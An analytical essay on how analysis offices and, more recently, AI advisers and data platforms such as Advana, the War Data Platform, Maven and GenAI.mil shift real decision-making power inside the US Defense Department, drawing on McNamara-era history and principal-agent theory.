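# How Decision-Support Systems Shift Power Between Government Agencies: The Record of Systems Analysis and the Case of AI Advisers

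## What systems analysis was, and whom an adviser serves

Systems analysis compares the costs and measured effects of different ways to reach a goal. Economists, mathematicians and engineers developed it in the 1950s at RAND, a California research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, brought it into the Pentagon. The Department of Defense (which has also used the name Department of War since 2025) has kept a staff for such work ever since, now called the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). Its analysts estimate what weapons will cost, compare the forces the Army, Navy and other services ask for with others the same money would buy, and set out options for the Secretary.

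The Pentagon's office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) has, by its own description, about 150 people and "no direct decision authority". Defense One's *Here's how to fix the Pentagon's CAPE office* (2023) reported that the House Armed Services Committee voted 58 to 1 that year for a defense bill that would have abolished it. The bill was very large, so the vote doesn't show that 58 members objected to CAPE. Still, somebody thought an office that only gives advice was worth abolishing, which is hard to explain unless advice carries a power of its own. Government agencies have since begun to give AI systems some of the same work of summarizing, comparing and recommending, and if advice carried power when it came from economists, it may also do so when it comes from these systems.

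### The parts of an analysis

Alain Enthoven (1968), in an *Oral History Transcript* for the Lyndon B. Johnson Library, described the method as he had practiced it. He was the RAND economist who ran the Pentagon's first systems analysis staff. The analyst first works out what the department is trying to do and reduces that to something measurable. Next comes the full range of ways to do it, with an estimate of what each would cost. The choice then falls on whichever way achieves the most for a fixed sum, or achieves a fixed amount for the least money. So an analysis has an objective, alternatives and costs. It also needs a model, which links what one buys to what one gets, and a measure of merit, the quantity by which the analyst ranks the alternatives. (The older literature calls this last item the criterion.)

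In an invented example, the Army must be able to land 60,000 tons of supplies at a distant port within 30 days of an order. It can buy transport aircraft or fast cargo ships. Over ten years, counting purchase, crews, fuel and bases, an aircraft costs $200 million and a ship $500 million. The model is simple arithmetic. An aircraft carries 50 tons and completes 20 trips in the 30 days, so it delivers 1,000 tons, while a ship carries 10,000 tons and has time for one voyage. The measure of merit is tons delivered by day 30. Delivering all 60,000 tons takes 60 aircraft, which cost $12 billion, or six ships, which cost $3 billion. If we fix the budget at $3 billion instead, six ships deliver 60,000 tons and 15 aircraft deliver 15,000, so the ships have the same four-to-one advantage.

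Now suppose that the Army could lose the war in the first week, and that the commander cares about tons delivered by day 5. The ships are still at sea and have delivered nothing, while the 15 aircraft have made three trips each and delivered 2,250 tons in total. The ranking has reversed because somebody changed the measure, even though the aircraft and ships are the same.

The word "systems" in systems analysis refers to the habit of defining problems broadly. Enthoven explained that to study how many B-52 bombers to buy, his staff would start with all the strategic forces, offensive and defensive, and work down to the airplanes together with their airfields, warning systems, pilots and supplies. Analysts who consider only the cost of ocean shipping may miss that much of the expense comes from transferring cargo between kinds of transport.

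Officials also applied the method outside defense. In the 1960s coal producers and railroads wanted tighter limits on imports of residual oil, the heavy fuel that power stations in the Northeast burned, arguing that more demand for coal would mean more jobs in Appalachia. McNamara led a cabinet committee on the question and assigned the economic analysis to Enthoven and his superior. They estimated the extra cost to electricity users for each job created. Enthoven recalled that the cost was at least $12,000 per job per year and probably many times that, depending on assumptions about supply and demand. The proposal lapsed, which he attributed less to this figure than to a forecast that nuclear power would soon make the question irrelevant.

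Enthoven insisted that analysis supports judgment and does not replace it. He held that the hard problems of defense have no best answer, only bad ones that a careful person can learn to avoid. That is a fair statement of the ideal, and it answers the caricature of a machine that turns facts into decisions. But it doesn't quite settle how much influence analysts have, because a Secretary who receives two options ranked by tons on day 30 can exercise judgment, but on a question somebody else has already framed.

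### From the wartime scientists to McNamara

Systems analysis grew out of operations research. During the Second World War, British and American scientists advised commanders on how to use equipment they already had, including how large to make a convoy and at what depth a charge dropped from an aircraft should explode. RAND's analysts studied what equipment to buy for a war that might come in ten years. Cost became central because money spent on one force could not be spent on another.

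By 1959 Enthoven was frustrated that RAND's studies, which he thought were good, were being filed away unused. He blamed the Defense Department's organization, and the historical record largely supports him. Congress had created the post of Secretary of Defense in 1947 with broad formal authority but little real control over the services. *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947–1961* recounts how the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military heads of the services, ignored both the first Secretary James Forrestal's strategic concept and the President's budget ceiling. The services' civilian heads kept direct access to the President and his budget bureau.

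The Defense Reorganization Act of 1958 put the Army, Navy and Air Force under the Secretary's "direction, authority and control" and enlarged his staff. He could now overrule a service about what it bought, but he still had little information or advice to base such a decision on. Enthoven recalled that the Chiefs recommended forces without anyone telling the Secretary what they would cost, and the budget staff recommended budgets without telling him what forces would go with them. Richard Neustadt, the political scientist who advised John F. Kennedy's transition team, thought the "central defect" of the Secretary's office was its "lack of civilian advisors".

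In *Defense Planning and Organization*, a paper from their time at RAND, Enthoven and Rowen (1961) compared the military services to a college student who lives on his father's money. The student gets a basic allowance and must talk his father into each purchase beyond it, law books one day and a car the next. What he receives depends on what he asks for, so he has no reason to weigh the car against the books. The services likewise submitted their "requirements" for approval. A succession of officials and then Congress tried to trim them, and the services defended what was left as the minimum for the country's safety. Hardly anyone asked whether a different mix of forces would do more for the same money.

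Others had noticed the waste. President Eisenhower and Henry Kissinger blamed rivalry between the services and wanted to unify them as far as politics allowed. Enthoven and Rowen disagreed. They thought rivalry useful, because services that compete for missions look for gaps in the country's defenses and criticize one another with real expertise. What the department lacked, in their view, was a central staff able to choose among the alternatives that the rivals threw up. (They conceded in the preface that they had since come to think worse of the rivalry.)

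McNamara made Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, his Comptroller, and Hitch recruited Enthoven. Together they introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS). Planning sets the purposes of the forces, programming works out the forces and costs needed over several years, and budgeting determines how much money to request from Congress. The department records the multiyear forces and costs in a database, now called the Future Years Defense Program. The old budget had sorted money by what it bought, such as personnel, procurement and research. PPBS kept those categories but also grouped all spending by the mission it served, such as nuclear retaliation, air and missile defense of the continent, or tactical air forces. Air Force bombers and Navy missile submarines now appeared together as two ways to carry out nuclear retaliation.

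The Secretary also began receiving several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or refuse. In 1968 the Chiefs agreed on forces that would have cost $110 billion; the department had asked Congress for close to $80 billion the year before. Under the new arrangement, the staff estimated the cost of the Chiefs' forces, worked out what forces the Comptroller's budget would buy, and gave the Secretary several options between the two.

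Comparing McNamara with his predecessor, Thomas Gates, cannot show how much of the change was the analysts' doing. Gates held the same legal powers and, according to *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947–1961*, made no significant use of them, which suggests that authority was not enough without a staff of one's own. But McNamara was also a centralizer by temperament, while Gates was more of a caretaker, so temperament may also explain the difference.

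### The office and its duties now

Enthoven's staff began in 1961 inside the Comptroller's office and became a separate office under an assistant secretary in 1965. From the mid-1970s it was called Program Analysis and Evaluation. In 2009 Congress passed the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act, which turned it into the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) and required it to produce independent cost estimates for major weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023) reports 157 authorized posts in fiscal year 2009, 180 in 2011 and 143 in 2020, with 187 planned from 2023. It also calculates that by 2021 the average analyst reviewed more than $30 billion of planned spending a year. The department was arguing for more staff and presumably chose that figure to impress, but the office is small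 relative to the spending it reviews. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2023) lists 157 people and a budget of $67.9 million for CAPE, at a time when the department was requesting $170 billion for procurement alone.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the President appoints CAPE's director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director is the principal adviser to the Secretary on costs and programs, owes the Secretary independent analysis, and may take views straight to the Secretary or the deputy without anyone's approval. The duties include:

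- estimating the cost of weapons programs;
- advising on the planning and programming phases of the budget system;
- writing the guidance for analyses of alternatives, the studies that compare possible solutions early in a major weapons program;
- reviewing programs and making sure that the information about them is accurate and complete.

Congress added to the list in December 2023. The director must now send the defense committees a classified report every year, with an unclassified summary, and brief them every quarter. If the director recommends departing from a requirement set by the military's Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the recommendation must include the affected service's estimate of the risks. The Secretary must maintain a separate team that reworks one of CAPE's questions at least every two years, using different assumptions. PolicyRisk's *Director of Cost Assessment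 and Program Evaluation*, a copy of the law as of April 2026, includes a further amendment that requires the director to pursue the statutory objectives of the acquisition system.

In this one statute the President chooses the adviser, the Secretary receives the advice, and Congress writes the duties and collects reports.

### One adviser, several principals

Economists and political scientists use principal-agent theory to study such arrangements, in which one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) follows the political scientist Gary Miller in listing the standard model's six assumptions. The agent's action affects the principal. The principal sees the result but not the action. The two want different things. A single principal sets the terms. Both sides know the rules and act rationally.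 Finally, the principal can make the agent a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A typical example is a driver who cannot tell whether the garage needed to replace the brakes. Theorists then look for payments, inspections and penalties that make the agent's best choice good for the principal too.

Much of this fits the Pentagon. A service that wants a bomber knows more about it than the Secretary does and has reason to understate its cost. An analysis office narrows that gap in knowledge. But the office is also an agent, with knowledge the Secretary can't easily check, so hiring it replaces part of the old problem with a smaller one of the same kind.

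The fourth assumption fits badly because "the government" that an adviser serves includes at least a department head, a President and a legislature, and they disagree, often by constitutional design. In 1958, Congress left the Chiefs free to bring it their dissent from the Secretary's policy. *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947–1961* quotes the phrase "legislated insubordination" for this, which was accurate from the Secretary's point of view. But the arrangement also served Congress, which could hear what the Secretary would rather have kept inside the department. Parliamentary systems have less of this particular conflict because the cabinet normally commands a majority, so the argument here relies on American institutions.

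The dispute behind the 2023 bill shows how an adviser can satisfy one principal and fail another. In December 2022 Congress passed a law requiring 31 amphibious ships, which carry Marines and their equipment. The Pentagon's next budget request left additional ships out of its five-year projections. In Defense One's *Republicans Want to Ax Pentagon Budget Office* (2023), a senior Republican aide complained that CAPE had decided not to listen to Congress. A senior defense official replied that the budget was largely complete when the law passed, and that the department had further questions about the most cost-effective way to carry the Marines. Both spoke anonymously and had a side to defend, but both accounts can be true. A Secretary who wants the cheapest way to move Marines would see an analyst who questions the number 31 as doing the job, while a legislator who voted for 31 would see the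 same analyst as reopening a settled question. Better cost data would not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about who had the right to decide the number of ships.

An adviser's *owner* is the organization that funds it, configures it and can change it or shut it down. CAPE's owner is, from day to day, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, although Congress votes the money and can abolish the office. The *whole principal* is everyone with a legitimate claim on the adviser's loyalty: the head of the department, the President and the legislature. McNamara had something like the whole principal in mind when, as Enthoven tells it, he reminded colleagues that he was a cabinet officer of the United States and answered to the President and the government as a whole. Enthoven admired this and added that most people in the department worked to advance their own project or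 service. He was in his last weeks in the job and was describing his own chief and office, so the passage is better evidence of their aspirations than of their conduct.

Loyalty to a whole principal may be incoherent if it means doing what each part of it wants, because an adviser with three masters can play them off against each other and end up obeying none. This objection is much weaker if loyalty only requires the adviser not to mislead any of them, and not to help one withhold from another what the other has a right to know.

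An *AI adviser* here means a system built on machine learning, usually a language model, that summarizes, compares or recommends while someone else makes the decision. The term covers a model that condenses the services' budget requests for an official, but not a program that grants or refuses a benefit by itself. If an official approves every recommendation unread, the model is a borderline case, because it is an adviser only on paper. Using an AI adviser also involves another party, the *vendor*, which is the company that builds the model and supplies it to the agency. McNamara's analysts had no vendor; he or his deputies hired them and could call them in to explain themselves.

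Wuttke and colleagues think that vendors weaken the last assumption of the standard model, because an agency that depends on outside suppliers and standard products can't dictate terms, and one that has let its own experts go will find it hard to take the work back. They also note that an AI system has no intentions of its own. They attribute gaps between its output and what the principal wanted to the training data, to developers' errors in specifying the model, or to a badly defined objective. That seems right but incomplete, because the problem of divergent interests mostly shifts to the people who chose the data and the objective, whose employers may have interests of their own.

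Two questions follow for any adviser, human or machine. The first is whose assumptions its advice rests on. When McNamara had Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army reconcile their rival calculations on missile defense, the two found that most of the disputed points hardly affected the result. The result depended on how the Soviet Union would react, which Enthoven recalled had received very little attention. Both staffs had nearly missed this, though they had opposed interests and every reason to find each other's mistakes. The second question is whom the adviser answers to: who can question the advice, who can have it corrected, and who can see what the others received.

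## How control of the data and the first draft gives an adviser power

McNamara's civilian staff kept the official figures on the country's forces and their costs, and wrote the first draft of the papers he used to decide what to change. These jobs look clerical, and neither gave the staff the right to decide anything. But every year, a general who wanted a different force had to start from the staff's figures and argue against the staff's paper.

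### McNamara's annual cycle

The figures were in the Five Year Defense Program, now the Future Years Defense Program (FYDP). Suppose it listed 200 escort ships for each of the next five years and the Navy wanted 220. In the 1950s the Secretary could set the Navy a budget ceiling, but the Navy largely decided what to buy under it, so it could have paid for the extra ships by giving up something else. Under McNamara the figure stayed at 200 until he or his deputy signed a change. The Navy had lost much of its freedom to make trades within its own budget, and it had to argue for changing a number the Secretary had already approved.

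The staff who kept the figures gained power. *Country Policy Planning and Program Budgeting*, a set of Pentagon papers from 1968, describes how the Comptroller's office maintained the statistics and turned each decision into a Program Change Document for signature. Because the program ran years ahead, a military service also found it harder to ask for a small first payment and mention the rest later. In *A Functional Analysis of Defense Department Decision-Making in the McNamara Administration*, the political scientist Hammond (1968) thought that few of the techniques were new. In his view, they had such a large effect because McNamara's staff combined them, which let officials see how a decision about current operations would affect programs four or five years later.

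Each year the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the civilian staff above the services, wrote the first draft as a series of Draft Presidential Memoranda. Each was formally a letter from the Secretary to the President that proposed forces for one kind of mission and argued for them. The 1968 papers list sixteen, on subjects from strategic nuclear forces to escort ships, with one assigned to the department's research director and one to its foreign policy office. The systems analysts presumably wrote most of the rest.

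The Joint Chiefs wrote before the analysts did. The cycle began with the Secretary's last posture statement (his yearly report to Congress on the forces) and the Joint Strategic Objectives Plan, in which the Chiefs set out what they thought the country needed. OSD staff talked with the services, and the analysts held a seminar. But the analysts used the Chiefs' plan as material for their own draft, which went up through Enthoven to McNamara before the services received it for comment. By then it contained a strategy and a force that followed from the strategy.

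The services, the Chiefs and other OSD offices then sent in their comments. Our imaginary Navy could object that 200 escorts were too few, but it had to dispute a specific part of the analysis, such as the count of Soviet submarines or the assumed size of convoys, so the analysts had already chosen what the disagreement would be about. The Navy's comments also went back through OSD, where the staff marked up the draft in red and green and prepared a summary memo. Similarly, the Chiefs' papers on other subjects went first to an assistant secretary, who then gave the Secretary an analysis of the Chiefs' views and a recommendation.

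After McNamara decided, OSD circulated a tentative record of his decisions, and the services and the Chiefs replied with a list of outstanding issues. The budget decisions came next, followed by a final record and then the posture statement that would begin the next cycle. The Navy could therefore argue again for its 20 ships, but it was now arguing against a decision instead of a draft. The Chiefs could still appeal to the President, but they formally appealed very few issues under McNamara or his successor, Clark Clifford.

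The civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force probably lost the most influence. *Country Policy Planning and Program Budgeting* calls this decline "steady and irreversible" and says it happened because they had no source of advice except their own service's staff. When a secretary endorsed what his service wanted, he told McNamara nothing new. McNamara apparently did not intend to weaken the secretaries, since he appointed several of his ablest assistants to these posts, hoping they would win their services over.

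The President gained and lost at once. *Civilian Control*, a historical study of McNamara's tenure, argues that McNamara's influence with Kennedy grew because he could bring one clear position for his whole department, while the State Department brought several or none. But a President who hears one position does not hear what the Chiefs would have said against it unless he asks. (Johnson, according to the 1968 papers, always wanted to know.)

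The Chiefs also stopped disagreeing openly. In the 1950s they had split on key issues more often than not, but under McNamara they almost never did. The 1968 papers attribute this to his changes and report that the Chiefs felt great pressure to hide or compromise their differences. The Chiefs backed every service's "requirements" and traded favors, so they might support a new naval facility in exchange for a less needed one for the Air Force. Maxwell Taylor, their chairman from 1962, gave a more personal explanation. He recalled that the Chiefs knew he was close to McNamara and would not bring forward a paper that McNamara wouldn't support. Either way, McNamara saw much less of the rivalry between the services, which Enthoven and Rowen had valued because rivals expose each other's mistakes.

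The account in the 1968 papers comes from inside the department and plainly favors the civilians. It is probably reliable about the order of the steps but less reliable about how often the civilians were right.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole named and modeled this kind of influence in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority goes to whoever knows enough to make a choice that the person with formal authority will accept.

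In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects. At least one is so bad that anyone who couldn't tell the projects apart would do nothing rather than pick blindly. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects would yield. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate, independently, with probability e. If the superior learns the yields, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, he recommends the project he likes best, and she accepts because she expects it to be better than nothing. If neither learns them, no project goes ahead.

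Put the Secretary and an analysis office into these roles, and let them study many issues instead of one. The Secretary informs himself on a share E of them and the adviser on a share e, so the adviser in effect settles

(1 − E) × e

of all issues. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, that is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The Secretary settles 20%. On the other 8% nobody has an informed proposal, and the existing plan continues. The Secretary has signed every decision, and nobody has broken a rule.

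A Secretary can benefit from such an adviser even though the adviser settles most issues. Suppose he values an outcome at 1 when he picks his own favorite, at 0.7 on average when he accepts the adviser's favorite, and at 0 when nothing changes. Alone, he can expect 0.2 per issue. With the adviser, he can expect 0.2 + (0.72 × 0.7), or about 0.70. If a service with equal knowledge but different aims writes the proposals instead, and he values its favorites at only 0.3, he can expect about 0.42. Someone else settles 72% of the issues in both cases, but the Secretary does better with the adviser because the adviser's aims are closer to his. On these numbers, McNamara's analysts could take power from the services and strengthen the Secretary while also gaining considerable power over him.

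The model also implies that a Secretary who wants good proposals has to leave some of them unchecked. An adviser benefits from extra effort only on issues the Secretary hasn't studied, which make up a share 1 − E of the total. As E rises, the adviser has less reason to learn anything, because a well-informed Secretary will probably overrule him.

The 72% rests on several assumptions, and some of them fit the Pentagon poorly:

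- The Secretary would rather accept the proposal than do nothing. In the Pentagon, doing nothing means leaving the FYDP as it is, which may be quite tolerable. A Secretary who can't judge a new bomber can refuse it and keep the old ones.
- There is only one informed proposer. In practice the research director's analysts often gave the Secretary evaluations that conflicted with those of Systems Analysis, and a person who can't judge either paper may still learn something from the fact that they disagree.
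- All issues count the same. A sensible Secretary studies the biggest ones himself, so 72% of the issues could be much less than 72% of the money.

The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have counted the real ones. But we know something about how E changed. In his first years McNamara spent most of his time on forces and budgets. Clifford, who took over in 1968, spent relatively little time on them and concentrated on Vietnam. He left most of these decisions to his deputy, Paul Nitze, who also sat on many committees and was, according to the 1968 papers, greatly overburdened. Nitze relied on Systems Analysis for advice on all force and budget questions. If E had fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 with e still at 0.9, the analysts' share in the model would have risen from 45% to 72% without any change in the rules. The 1968 papers show that Nitze depended on the analysts, but not how often he would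 have chosen differently with more time.

### What Laird changed

Melvin Laird, who became Secretary of Defense under President Nixon in 1969, reversed the order of drafting. Acquisition Talk's blog post *How McNamara's top-down structure was flipped, but equally insidious forces prevailed* describes the new process, quoting an unpublished history of the budget system by Vance Gordon, Dave McNicol and Bryan Jack. OSD gave the services broad guidelines, and each service wrote its own plan, the Program Objective Memorandum. OSD's analysts checked the plans against the guidelines and wrote up the problems they found in Issue Papers. Laird then issued his decisions, which went into the FYDP.

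Much of McNamara's system survived. The department still had analysts and the multiyear program, with its categories such as strategic forces and general purpose forces, and the Secretary had as much formal authority as before. But the analysts no longer wrote the first draft. A variation on the earlier example shows the effect. The Secretary again informs himself on 20% of issues. On the remaining 80%, the service's plan now stands unless the analysts object. If they have time to write Issue Papers on a quarter of those, and the Secretary takes their side every time, they settle 20% of all issues and the services settle 60%. The analysts may know just as much as they did under McNamara, but after 1969 the service's proposal, rather than OSD's, stood when no one objected.

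This is the best evidence that the power came from the position in the procedure as well as from the method, but it isn't conclusive. Gordon, McNicol and Jack establish who wrote what, and they call the later process "much more decentralized", but in the quoted passage they don't compare the forces that the two systems produced. Laird chose the new procedure because he wanted a different relationship with the services, so he might have sided with them more often under the old procedure too.

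Acquisition Talk does not present the change as a loss. The post objects that McNamara's system let some 200 analysts with little or no military experience plan the whole force, and it puts more blame on rigid, long-term paper planning than on who goes first. This criticism is about how well the analysts used their power, and it presupposes that they had it.

### Was the Pentagon an unusually easy case?

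In October 1965 President Johnson's budget bureau issued instructions for spreading the Pentagon's methods across the federal government. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967), James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who became Secretary of Defense six years later, warned against expecting the same results elsewhere. He favored the method but called the Defense Department an "abnormally easy place to apply program budgeting and systems analysis".

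He had several reasons. Since 1958 the Secretary of Defense had held enough authority to impose his will on the services, while the heads of some civilian departments had little control over their own agencies. Most defense decisions fell within one department, but a decision about rivers or forests might involve the Bureau of Reclamation, the Army's Corps of Engineers, the Forest Service and several others, none of which could carry out an analysis that covered them all. Civilian agencies also served voters whom Congress listened to. Defense supplied few goods that influential voters wanted for themselves, and only base closings regularly provoked serious resistance. Finally, McNamara inherited years of research and data on defense problems, while in much of civilian government nobody had yet defined the problems.

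Schlesinger's example of what happens elsewhere is a proposed dam at Marble Canyon, on the Colorado River. Congress had long required cost-benefit calculations for such projects. The Bureau of Reclamation calculated the dam's costs by assuming it would run at 80% of capacity. Under criticism, it later described a use that implied 50%, but nobody made it recalculate. The bureau wanted the dam, did the analysis and had a willing audience, so the calculation didn't reduce its power.

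I think he was right about how far the Pentagon's experience generalizes, but wrong that even Congress had only a nominal influence on how the department divided its money. The dispute over 31 amphibious ships and the House vote to abolish CAPE are now hard to reconcile with that claim. After Laird's reversal, the analysts' position weakened even though the law of 1958 was still in force and the services had no more voters behind them than before. Conditions that favor analysts are therefore not enough to preserve their power if the Secretary wants to share the drafting.

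Schlesinger also doubted that agencies would hand over their data. "Knowledge is a form of power," he wrote, and an agency with an established position has little reason to give it away. He expected the older agencies to hide some information and release much of the rest in distorted form.

### Advana and the War Data Platform

The comptroller's office, which had once housed Enthoven's staff, later built a database called Advana (short for "advancing analytics") to bring such information together. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* describes it as an accounting tool for tracking the Pentagon's purchases and where they were sent. The article dates its launch to 2021, though the department places the start in President Trump's first term. The department's leaders pushed commanders and offices "hard", in one official's word, to adopt it. Within months it had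 some 20,000 users in 42 organizations. In July 2022 the department's inspector general criticized parts of the military for joining too slowly. By 2023 it had more than 72,000 users.

The FYDP records what the department has approved. Advana held more data on what was actually happening, such as where munitions were and what a contract had cost. An official who once had to ask a service for such a figure could now look it up. But so could many people in the services, and a database open to 72,000 users does not give its owner the advantage OSD's analysts had when only they had seen the draft. The owner has a narrower advantage, because it decides which sources to connect, who gets an account, and whose number to use when two sources disagree. Officials told Defense One that coordination had become faster and more accurate. They didn't describe a case in which OSD used Advana to overrule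 a service about its forces or budget, so it is only an inference that Advana shifted power in this way.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), founded under President Biden to run the department's data and AI programs, soon took over Advana from the comptroller. In its own history, CDAO lists Advana among the four OSD organizations that were working together on digital matters in 2021. In June 2024, CDAO paused development because demand had strained the system. It planned to separate the urgent and often classified needs of combat units from slower business records, and to pay for the work through contracts worth up to $15 billion over ten years.

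Then in 2025 CDAO lost nearly 60% of its staff, including two of its top architects, as the new administration cut the civilian workforce. The department put the $15 billion plan on hold. Current and former officials told Defense One that officers had begun to keep data to themselves again, and that in a few places people were back to making requests by phone and email. The department called claims of dysfunction unfounded. If the officials were right, central control of data is weaker than it looks on an organization chart, because it needs constant maintenance and a service can regain its old position by letting a connection lapse.

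Two memoranda of January 9, 2026 tried to prevent that. The first, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), split the program into three. The core became the War Data Platform, which supplies data to AI tools and other software across the department. A second part, Advana for Financial Management, supports the comptroller's effort to pass an audit by 2028, and a third covers the remaining applications. The Deputy Secretary ordered CDAO to give the comptroller "the same independence and control as a Service". This improved the comptroller's position, but the office that had created the system was now one of several using a platform that someone else ran.

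The second memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), went further by authorizing CDAO to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. It gave the services 30 days to hand over their current catalogs of their data and how to access it. Anyone who refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who can fix the problem or take it to the Deputy Secretary.

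The seven-day rule does for data roughly what the FYDP did for forces. Previously, a service could refuse a request by not answering, and CDAO would have had to find someone willing to force the issue. Now the service must explain its refusal to an official who is also CDAO's superior. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the department moved CDAO under Research and Engineering in 2025; it had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. CDAO therefore gained power over the services' data at about the same time as it moved down a level in the hierarchy. The rule is published, but there is no public count of the refusals it has overturned, and the Department of War could hardly have known in January whether the services would find quieter ways to resist.

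The War Data Platform now draws on more than 700 data sources, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026), and Research and Engineering kept operational control of it. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the platform serves as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. MeriTalk reported that an earlier inspector general's audit of Advana found that CDAO had connected 78 of 387 source systems without data-sharing agreements, had no effective process for monitoring who used Advana, and had not set up checks that the data arrived accurate and complete. CDAO had also given 26 of 29 users with special privileges access without accurate and complete request forms. It disagreed with 10 of the 12 recommendations, including one to arrange the missing agreements immediately,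 and said it planned to use fewer such agreements in future.

These findings bear on power as well as data management. A data-sharing agreement is one way for a service to set conditions on how others use its figures, and 78 systems had none. And if the department's official figure is wrong, the service that knows better must now persuade the department to distrust it.

The Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, benefits from the department's data platform even though his office does not run it. Vincent (2026), in *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*, reports that his staff identified 70 critical systems that hold most of the department's financial data and set up regular feeds from them. They use software from Databricks and Palantir to follow transactions from one system to the next and look for mismatches. Hurst said that repairing all the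 old systems in two years was not feasible, so his office was building an "authoritative data environment" for the audit instead. Staff who can follow a payment across 70 systems will see discrepancies that no single service can see. The comptroller also helps to build the budget, so someone will probably use this knowledge at some point to question a service's request. So far, though, the only use he has described is the audit.

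None of these offices has quite the control over both the data and the first draft that Systems Analysis had in 1965. CDAO controls the data but does not write the first version of the services' programs. CAPE reviews programs and writes options for the Secretary but does not own the platform. Under the AI strategy, however, military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now go to CAPE's director for "resourcing adjustment", which uses CAPE's influence over money to press commanders to adopt CDAO's tools.

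### Maven and GenAI.mil

The Maven Smart System again supplies both the data and the first draft. Maven is a software platform, built mainly by the company Palantir, that collects military intelligence on a shared map and helps users find and strike targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the steps. Models pick out possible targets in drone or satellite video, and a human analyst checks them. The software then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, which users can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer chooses one and orders the attack in the same program.

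That ranked list is a kind of first draft, and the officer who receives it has much less time than McNamara did. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026. One person approving them all in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each, though many people worked at once and planners may have studied some of the targets long before. Haste lowers E, the share of issues on which the decision-maker is independently informed, and so does the loss of other sources of information. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton 2026) reports the department's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of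 more than 2,000. This gain in efficiency also left far fewer people who had looked at the evidence for themselves and could tell the commander that the list was wrong.

The conclusion that power has therefore moved from commanders to the people who configure Maven is an inference. CSIS holds that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigor, and nobody has shown that its owner adjusts the ranking to suit itself. Software has no preferred project, so when the formula for real authority is applied to Maven, the adviser has to be whoever chose the data and objectives behind the ranking.

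The changes in Maven's ownership are easier to establish. The project began in 2017 under the Under Secretary for Intelligence. In 2022 the department divided most of it between CDAO, which paid for the licenses and handled text, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled imagery and produced the models that recognize objects in it. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the agency to transfer administration and oversight of the Maven Smart System to CDAO. *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that he also moved the power to authorize the system's operation from the agency to Research and Engineering, and moved its contracts to an agreement that the Army manages. Most of the control thus passed from an intelligence agency to the organization of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering,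 which includes CDAO. It may move again, because Feinberg also asked for a study of whether Maven should later go to a new office for command and control.

Feinberg also ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September 2026. That status gives Maven its own budget line and a place in the FYDP, the database that gave McNamara's staff their baseline. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) that the services don't begin work such as training and maintenance until they see that something is a program of record. On her account, then, the FYDP entry gives the services work to do for a system that another office runs.

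People who can see Maven's display also have an advantage over those who can't. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that Maven had over 50,000 users and gave a single display to everyone from operators in the field to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the President. Stanley named no one in Congress as a user. A President who can see the same display as the operators depends less on what the people between them choose to tell him. This may well weaken the staffs who used to prepare his briefings, though no source describes that happening.

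GenAI.mil is the department's portal to commercial language models, and CDAO runs it too. Stanley counted more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there in August 2026. CDAO has also moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for defense policy documents, into the portal. A junior officer who wants to know what the rules allow may therefore get the answer from a system whose models and sources CDAO selects.

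But the portal could also spread power. Systems Analysis had its advantage partly because few others could produce a quantitative paper of the same quality in time. If every office can have a competent draft within minutes, the services can answer OSD's papers with their own, and writing the first draft may give less of an advantage. Whether this happens depends on details that are not public. The AI strategy requires CDAO to measure how much people use AI systems and what they achieve with them, and to base future funding mainly on those measures, so the owner will know which offices rely on the tools. Stanley's written statement did not cover who, if anyone, can read what users ask. An owner able to read a service's questions while it prepared its budget would know its doubts before it submitted anything, an advantage McNamara's analysts never had.

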